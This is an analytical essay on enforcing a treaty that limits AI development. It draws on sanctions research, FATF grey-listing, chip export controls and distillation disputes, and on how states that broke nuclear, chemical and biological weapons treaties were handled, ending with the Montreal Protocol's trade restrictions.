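A government thinking of breaking an AI treaty would care less about the legal basis of a penalty than about its cost. In the simplest model of deterrence, the government obeys if the chance of detection (*p*) times the penalty (*S*) exceeds the gain from cheating (*G*):

*p* × *S* > *G*

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $40 billion to a government, other states have a 60% chance of discovering it, and the penalty is $100 billion in lost trade. The expected penalty is $60 billion, so a government that cared only about money would not cheat. But penalties usually do less damage in practice than in theory. The table adds evasion, delay and doubt about whether other states will act to this case. All the numbers are illustrative.

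| What the government takes into account | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| A 60% chance of detection | $60 billion |
| It can recover 30% of its losses by trading with other countries | $42 billion |
| The penalty starts three years late, and it discounts future losses by 10% a year | $32 billion |
| There is an 80% chance that other states carry out the threat | $25 billion |

The government would now cheat, and the nominal penalty would have to exceed about $158 billion to stop it. Neither ending the delay nor stopping all evasion would be enough alone, since the expected penalty would rise to only $34 billion or $36 billion, respectively. Doing both would raise it to $48 billion, which is enough to deter the government.

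The formula assumes that the violator keeps its gain after it is caught. If other states could also take the gain away, a penalty of about $27 billion, instead of $67 billion, would be enough in the simple case with no evasion, delay or doubt. An AI treaty cannot count on taking the gain away, because nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy of a trained model. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance might accept any penalty.

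The doubt in the last row arises because a penalty also costs the states that impose it. If an embargo cost them $20 billion in lost sales and prevented only $15 billion of harm from this one project, they would impose it only if they expected it to deter later violators too. Each state would also prefer to let the others impose it. A government planning to cheat can anticipate this reluctance.

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, finds that the costs to a state of imposing sanctions are usually small and short-lived. One reason is that states tend to sanction smaller economies and choose measures that spare their own. The historical record therefore comes mostly from cases in which the threat was fairly cheap to carry out.

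### How often sanctions have worked

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They rated each case since the First World War on two four-point scales, for how far the target met the demands and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two ratings and counted a score of nine or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded at least partly in 34% of cases. The rate was 51% when the sanctioning state wanted a modest change of policy and 31% when it wanted to weaken the target's military power.

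In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape examined an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the successes. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force and found no evidence in eight that the target had given in. Most of the rest were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions, or were too unclear to judge.

Much of this disagreement arises because Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped. Pape's number is more relevant to a treaty that relies on market access alone. Under MIRI's draft, which keeps force in reserve, a case in which sanctions only contributed could also count as a success.

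Felbermayr and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of imposed sanctions succeed. Sanctions work better when many countries join in and when the target has less at stake. A $10 billion loss may be enough to change a farm subsidy but not to end a war, so whether a penalty is large enough depends on how much the target values what it would give up.

### Why successful threats go uncounted

A government that expects to give in under sanctions has good reason to give in before they start, so the governments that end up under sanctions are disproportionately stubborn. Suppose 100 governments consider doing something forbidden. Fifty drop the idea because they expect sanctions, 30 back down after an explicit threat, and 20 go ahead and come under sanctions, of which five later give in. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25%, and one that included explicit threats would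 find 70%. If researchers also knew which governments had privately dropped the idea, they would find 85%.

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions, collected from news archives and other records. In 567 of them (40%), governments threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Felbermayr and colleagues report that an analysis of an earlier version of these data found that targets changed their policies in over half of all cases when threats were included.

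That figure may be too optimistic for an AI treaty. Nearly half of the 1,412 cases are purely trade disputes, in which a government that gives way might lose some tariff revenue or annoy an industry. Giving up a frontier AI programme would be a much larger concession.

The figure may be too low in another respect. Morgan and colleagues left out most standing threats, such as an American law that would punish any country for testing a nuclear device, because counting every country that never tested one as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. Penalties written into an AI treaty would be standing threats, and if they worked perfectly, the data would not record their success. But a state that never exceeded a compute threshold might have lacked the money or the chips to do so, so its compliance would be weak evidence that the penalties worked.

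Explicit threats work better when they are precise, when the expected cost is high and when people inside the target country can influence its policy. The first two conditions are reasons for a treaty to name the penalty for each breach. The third is hard to meet with authoritarian governments, and with secret projects anywhere, because companies and voters cannot press their leaders to stop something they do not know about.

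### Sanctions that stay in place

*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of cases, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. The collection does not include threats of sanctions. Its success ratings are based mainly on announcements by the sanctioning governments, which may have claimed success to end a policy they no longer wanted.

The success rate also depends on whether one counts unfinished cases. Of the 455 cases in which governments cited human rights, about 40% were still in force and another 40% had ended in total or partial success. The success rate is about two-fifths of all cases, or two-thirds of those that had ended.

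Governments lift sanctions much less often than they impose them. Sanctions from the 2010s that have ended lasted an average of 2.7 years, but 5.4% of sanctions from the 1950s are still in force. Because of that record, a state that broke an AI treaty would be harder to convince that complying would end its penalty.

### How Russia found other buyers

The sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 show how far a large economy can limit the damage. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. American and Canadian sanctions had the strongest effect, and British and Japanese sanctions the weakest.

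China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and nearly 75% in early 2023, according to a study that Felbermayr and colleagues cite. Some of the increase was oil that Europe no longer bought. But Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than such diversion can explain, which suggests that trading with them had become easier. Yalcin and colleagues think this might have offset Russia's losses or even left it better off, though they did not calculate the net effect.

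Sanctions have denied Russia more than $450 billion, including frozen reserves and lost oil taxes, according to an estimate cited by the think tank CEPA. Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine, and few sanctions researchers had expected it to. Most of them supported the sanctions anyway, because a costly penalty might deter the next invasion. Members of an AI treaty could justify penalties in the same way, but they would have to keep paying for an embargo that was visibly failing to stop the AI project it targeted.

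States can try to close such gaps by punishing the target's other trading partners. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. According to research that Felbermayr and colleagues describe, pressure on other countries has harmed Cuba's economy more than the direct loss of trade with the United States.

Sanctions on oil are a poor model for sanctions on the most advanced chips in one way. Russia could find new customers for its oil because many countries use it, but a state cut off from TSMC could not easily find another factory of the same quality. Chips are easier to smuggle than oil, however, because even a small shipment is worth a great deal.

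### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

Most of these sanctions had nothing to do with a treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, brings together 224 studies of treaties. The exceptions to the finding in its title were treaties on trade and finance, which consistently did what their drafters intended. In other fields, such as security, human rights and the environment, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that showed potential to make it more effective.

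This is some of the best general evidence for putting penalties in an AI treaty, but it does not show that adding them would make a weak treaty strong. States accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply. A treaty with strict enforcement may therefore work well partly because reluctant governments stayed out of it.

The success of trade and finance treaties, which encourages supporters of market access, may not carry over to an AI treaty that uses trade only as a punishment. Members of a trade agreement keep it largely because they want the trade, whereas a cap on AI training would require states to give up something they want.

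### What grey-listing costs a country

The effect of a penalty is easier to measure with FATF's grey list, because listing dates are public. The IMF estimate that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed comes from Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They studied 89 mostly emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. To separate the effect of listing from influences such as American interest rates, they used lasso, a statistical method that selects the most relevant variables from many candidates.

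The percentage is of quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion in a quarter, not $7.6 billion. In a simpler comparison of the quarters around listing, Kida and Paetzold also saw inflows drop sharply and then recover.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a much smaller effect. It compares flows just before and just after FATF published each listing, which isolates the effect of publication if nothing else changed abruptly on those dates. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4% of quarterly GDP, or $300 million to $350 million in the same example. With a rise in outflows included, the estimated total is about 0.65% of annual GDP.

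This method leaves out anything banks and investors did earlier because they expected a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui also estimated the average fall over several quarters before and after listing, and found it was between 1.3 and 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The effect was stronger in emerging economies, but even there capital inflows fell by only about 2.5%, a third of the IMF figure. Some earlier studies found no clear effect at all. The 7.6% estimate is therefore best treated as the high end of the range.

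When a country left the list, it regained only 40 to 70% of what it had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because banks need time and money to rebuild relationships they have closed. A lasting loss gives governments a stronger reason to avoid being listed, but a listed country has less to gain from reform. An AI treaty that relied on private companies would face the same difficulty, since a cloud provider that had left a country might not return as soon as inspectors cleared it.

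These estimates also count only money sent through formal channels, so they overstate the economic loss if some payments shifted to informal dealers or cryptocurrencies.

### Whether listed states changed their laws

Even a small loss can lead a government to change policy if the change demanded is also small. In 2019, the political scientist Julia Morse found that being on FATF's list led countries to criminalize terrorist financing sooner. According to U4's research review, *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, Morse's explanation is that banks use the list to decide where to put their money, and governments change policy to keep that money.

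About three-quarters of the jurisdictions that FATF has publicly identified went on to make the reforms it required. The success rate for sanctions is one-quarter, but the two figures measure different things. FATF mostly asks for laws, registers and better-trained officials, while states often use sanctions to demand that leaders give up a war, a weapon or their own power. Many of the governments FATF identified might also have passed some of the laws anyway.

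Some countries reformed quickly. Iceland and Malta left FATF's list after about a year, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. Mauritius, listed in 2020, created a compulsory register of companies' real owners and began punishing firms that broke the rules. FATF took it off the list after a successful visit in October 2021. South Africa passed a broad law against financial crime in December 2022, during its year of observation, but FATF listed it anyway.

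South Africa's law is an example of a threat influencing a state, though fear of being listed may be greater than the evidence supports. According to La Trobe University (2024), businesses and campaigners in some countries pressed their governments to comply by citing the economic harm they could face. A business leader in South Africa warned that a long stay on the list could cost up to 3% of GDP. U4 also reports that a 2022 study found no sign that capital flows shrank in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after they were listed.

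A new law does not necessarily change what happens in practice. Uganda passed a series of laws against money laundering and terrorism between 2015 and 2017 and left FATF's list in November 2017. FATF put it back in February 2020, after an evaluation found it non-compliant on 21 of the 40 Recommendations. Senegal struggled to finish its plan partly because it lacked money and trained staff, which pressure could not supply. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern flows of money and do not show whether money laundering declined.

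An AI treaty could probably use a blacklist to get governments to register chips or license data centres, which are administrative changes like those FATF asks for. A demand to close a leading laboratory would be closer to the cases in which sanctions usually fail.

### What chip controls can and cannot show

Export controls already limit China's AI capacity. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules apply even to foreign manufacturers that use American technology, including TSMC. Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of chip-making machines.

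The United States has changed its export restrictions on chips several times. In 2023 it restricted the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. It stopped sales of another such chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. The licensing rule of November 2026 also covers data centre operators in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

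These controls test whether a group of suppliers can deny hardware to a country that wants it. They do not test deterrence, because China had not broken an AI agreement and the United States has not named anything China could do to end the restrictions. When the rules loosen for commercial reasons and tighten again, a government has little reason to think its own conduct makes a difference.

By that standard, the controls on advanced chips have partly worked. China has added far less AI computing power than the United States since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But American companies also spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones, so the United States would probably have had a large lead even without the controls.

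Evasion has been substantial. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, smuggled chips give China about half as much AI computing power as all its other chips combined. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, which helps those suppliers improve. Sanctioned economies often adapt this way. Felbermayr and colleagues report that trade sanctions led some branches of Iranian farming to raise output by up to 30%. Advanced chips are much harder to produce than crops, particularly without the best chipmaking machines, but the threat of cutting off China's supply will weaken as its own industry improves.

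### How to read a three-month gap

China's best models are close to the frontier despite the shortage of chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap can be wider for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

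Benchmark comparisons between American and Chinese models cannot show on their own that the controls failed. Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, but chips also heavily affect how many copies a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can run. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have not released. And nobody knows how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy chips since 2022. It might have disappeared, or Chinese companies might be ahead.

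When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, it kept the model's weights private and claimed that the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the claim is true, China's best closed model may be less than three months behind theirs.

After four years of the controls, China was still not far behind the frontier. That might be acceptable if the aim is to preserve an American lead. It would not be enough for a treaty that sets a ceiling on AI, because a violator delayed by a few months would still reach the forbidden level.

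### Learning from another company's model

Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

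Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American AI models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, the chip controls may have held China back more than the three-month gap suggests, because Chinese companies would be further behind without American models to learn from. A treaty embargo would then have to cover access to models as well as chips. Restricting access to models is difficult when a customer can conceal its identity by using a foreign company or thousands of accounts, and impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. If distillation was only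 one factor, much of China's progress would have happened even under a perfect ban on it.

### China's own export controls

China is preparing similar restrictions. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules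 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft weakens the argument that developing countries can rely on Chinese AI because it comes without political conditions. These countries could keep the models they have already downloaded, but Beijing could refuse to license the next ones. That would give Beijing some of the power over Zambia or Indonesia that Washington holds through chips.

With both licensing systems in place, the United States and China could together deny a third country most of the world's advanced AI hardware and many of its best models. If only one took part, the target could turn to the other, as Russia turned to China and India when Europe stopped buying its oil.

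## What happened to states that broke nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

An AI treaty would have to deter states from secretly building what they had promised not to build. Few of the sanctions that researchers have counted punished a treaty breach of this kind, and the closest precedents involve nuclear and chemical weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allowed the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them. Every other party promises under Article II never to acquire any, and under Article III lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises these other parties' right to civilian nuclear energy and to help in developing it. Article VI commits all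 parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have neglected this commitment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no penalties of its own. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The board tells the state to remedy the breach and reports its non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The board can also withdraw the IAEA's technical help, but only the Council can order every country to impose sanctions. No country has a veto on the board, but the five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons each have one on the Council.

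Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. A state that shuts inspectors out can therefore be reported even if they have no proof that it is making a bomb.

### Iraq: disarmed, then invaded

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They looked only at what Iraq had declared and missed a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at the same site. Israel had bombed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that this attack pushed Saddam Hussein's government into a more determined and better hidden weapons programme.

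Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council had imposed a trade embargo when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and it now made disarmament a condition of lifting the embargo. It also gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks driving away with enrichment equipment. The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement the next month, and over the following years inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme and destroyed much of its chemical arsenal.

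Enforcement worked better here than in any of the later cases, but Iraq had been defeated and had no ally on the Council willing to protect it. It had more protection in the 1980s, when the United States supported its war effort against Iran and the Council imposed no sanctions for its use of mustard gas and nerve agents in that war.

Iraq then failed to prove that it had disarmed. It had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, kept poor records of the destruction, and obstructed inspections for years. American officials also suggested that sanctions would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, which gave the government less reason to cooperate. The embargo lasted nearly 13 years and greatly harmed civilians. After the United States led an invasion in 2003, American investigators found no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A government that had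 deleted a forbidden AI model could have the same trouble proving it.

### North Korea: out of the treaty and into the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, the inspectors analysed samples from its Yongbyon complex and concluded that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. China opposed sanctions, so the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate.

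In 1994 the United States made a deal with North Korea, offering fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had given notice in 1993 and had suspended that withdrawal with only one day left to run.

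The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. By 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports, but North Korea had by then carried out six nuclear tests. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

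A UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions, for example by moving cargo between ships at sea. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal, and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions remain legally binding.

To prevent this kind of exit, MIRI's draft requires a departing state to surrender its large chip clusters first, but someone would still have to collect them.

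### Iran: snapback, air strikes and a missing stockpile

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for the first, in December 2006.

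Iran agreed in 2015 to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying, but President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and in February 2021 it stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal. Any government considering an AI treaty could conclude that compliance does not guarantee relief if a new president dislikes the agreement.

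The deal's snapback rule was supposed to make the penalty for Iran just as certain. DiCarlo (2025), in *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*, described how Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was failing to meet its commitments. The Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions relief in place. It did not, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September.

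Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they have blocked much of what the UN needs to enforce them. They dispute that the procedure for restoring the sanctions was legal, and Iran's ambassador told the Security Council that the underlying resolution had expired on 18 October 2025, according to UN News (2025). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee that should oversee the sanctions has no chair and no panel of experts. Some governments apply the sanctions anyway. The United States and 40 other countries met in Prague in January 2026 to discuss how to apply them, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026).

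Snapback also led Iran to suspend an agreement it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo that September, which had made progress toward restoring inspectors' access, the Arms Control Association reports. Drafters who wanted to copy snapback for AI would need to make the appointment of investigators automatic too, and expect the accused state to retaliate by restricting inspections.

By then Iran had also come under military attack. The IAEA's board had again found it in non-compliance in June 2025. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning. The United States later joined in, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

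The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left the IAEA knowing much less about its program. The agency has not been able to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Its director general warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA also does not know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2025, the IAEA reported that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites. A year later, after a second war, they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter.

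The United States and Israel began that second war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end it, but fighting resumed in July. In early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, but at a lower intensity, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

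On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and the next day Russia's envoy said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances".

Iran says it is not breaking its obligations. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told the board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that treaty law allows a state to suspend duties it cannot perform. He added that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety and had never found that Iran diverted any material. The safety argument has some force while strikes continue, but it does not explain why Iran has not told the IAEA where the uranium is, and the board can act without proof of diversion. The Western governments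 on the board say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

MIRI cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for disabling a dangerous AI project. If the enriched uranium survived, Iran still has material that took years to make, and foreign inspectors can no longer monitor it. A state could move a copy of a trained model out of a data centre before an attack far more easily than it could move uranium.

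### Syria: chemical attacks by a treaty member

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, soon after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and the United States did not carry out the threatened strikes. But President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. It listed 26 sites, and the OPCW believed there were about 100 more, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). In a statement carried by HSToday, the United States assessed that Syrian forces used chemical weapons at least 50 times after Syria joined the convention.

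Investigators identified who was behind chemical attacks in Syria long before anyone penalised them. In 2016 a joint UN and OPCW team found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and a year later it found them responsible for a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW's own staff name those responsible.

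The new team reported in April 2020 on three attacks in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin in two of them and a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof in the third. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records that Syria then had 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, reveal any others and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

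In April 2021 OPCW members took away Syria's right to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and the penalty was the first of its kind since the OPCW's creation in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Russia complained in the Security Council that the investigators had never visited the site of another attack, in Saraqib, according to a United Nations record. But Syria had refused to cooperate with them. An AI treaty would need a rule to stop states from barring inspectors and then dismissing their findings because they had not visited the site.

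The convention does not let members expel a state, Syria Direct notes. This was probably for the best, because Syria still had to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons. But losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for its survival. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, the envoy of Syria's new government dates the last documented chemical attack to 5 December 2024, three days before rebels overthrew Assad.

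Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the new government opened suspected sites, where inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* points out that Syria had not met the original condition of completing every measure demanded in 2020. Nineteen of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open. OPCW members had relaxed the condition in November 2025 by letting the Executive Council take progress into account. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) says that this decision sets no precedent. With a fixed list of conditions, a violator knows how to end its penalty, but holding Syria to the list would have kept punishing a cooperative government for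 what its predecessor had hidden.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon afterwards. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer.

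In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to visit the city. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but no state was ever penalised for it under the convention.

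Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose its drug companies' secrets. AI companies could raise a similar objection.

### Detection, delay and protection

| State | How others learned of the breach | First UN or treaty penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors with free access after a war | UN embargo already in force | Nuclear programme dismantled; invasion in 2003 over weapons it no longer had |
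| North Korea | Analysis of samples | 13½ years after the board's first finding | About 50 warheads |
| Iran | Exile group, then inspectors | 15 months after the board's first finding | Limits under the 2015 deal; now war and a missing stockpile |
| Syria | UN and OPCW investigators | More than four years after investigators first blamed its forces | Attacks continued until the government fell |
| Soviet Union (biological weapons) | Suspicion after an accident, then a defector | None | Secret programme lasted about 20 years |

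Other governments eventually discovered all five breaches, though rarely through routine inspections alone. Exiles, defectors and laboratory samples mattered as much as those inspections, which supports using several methods to check on an AI project. The Soviet and Iraqi breaches were discovered only after years of secret work.

Penalties took even longer. Apart from Iraq, which was already under embargo, Iran had the shortest wait, at 15 months. At the current rate, the computing power of newly sold chips would more than triple in that time. Much of the delay came after investigators had finished, when powerful allies protected the accused states. Russia, for example, used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, which better monitoring would not have prevented.

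Military force had mixed results. Iraq admitted inspectors after losing the 1991 Gulf War, and Syria surrendered most of its declared chemicals under the threat of force alone. But chemical attacks in Syria continued after the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq targeted stockpiles that did not exist. The strikes on Iran destroyed known equipment but made the rest harder to find.

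### The states that never tried

A list of five violators leaves out the states that chose not to cheat, as do counts of imposed sanctions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and North Korea is the only one that built them after joining the NPT. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2023.

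Treaties are only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Most governments lacked the money or the motive to build a bomb, and many relied on American protection. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons largely because the threats it feared had receded, and it did so before joining the NPT in 1991. Still, inspections reassured neighbours that might otherwise have started their own programmes. Governments would have less reason to restrain themselves on AI without a treaty, since nearly all of them already want more capable AI.

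### Where AI differs from uranium and sarin

Private companies build frontier AI, as Wagman stressed, and sell it to millions of customers. Unlike closing a sarin factory, shutting down a suspected AI site would therefore hurt innocent users such as hospitals and banks.

Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish civilian from military work more easily than AI inspectors could. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, so a stockpile enriched to 60% needs an explanation. No measurement distinguishes an AI model for drug discovery from one that could help make a nerve agent, and the same model may do both. Inspectors have found uranium particles at undeclared sites years later, but a deleted training run may leave no trace.

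Limits on AI compute could go out of date much faster than limits on nuclear material. For decades, the IAEA has used roughly the same figure for how much nuclear material a bomb requires, while a compute threshold could become three times looser in a year. AI may be easier to control in one respect, because North Korea could mine its own uranium but cannot make the most advanced chips, which very few countries could supply.

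A treaty on AI would differ from these cases most in which states it had to restrain. The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons does not apply to the five permanent members of the Security Council, so the Council has never had to punish one of them for breaking it. A ban on superintelligence would apply first to two of the five, the United States and China.

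## Whether trade restrictions and aid keep states in a treaty

The members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 are phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has ratified the treaty, including the United States and China, and its members have never needed the Security Council to enforce it. To get countries to join, its drafters restricted trade with non-members and provided money for poorer members, and an AI treaty could use both measures.

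### Making it costly to stay out

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those from non-members, and to give no new aid or export credit for CFC plants in non-member countries. A country that stayed out to build a CFC industry would therefore have few foreign customers, and one without an industry would have few suppliers. Staying out became harder as more countries joined, because fewer were left to trade with.

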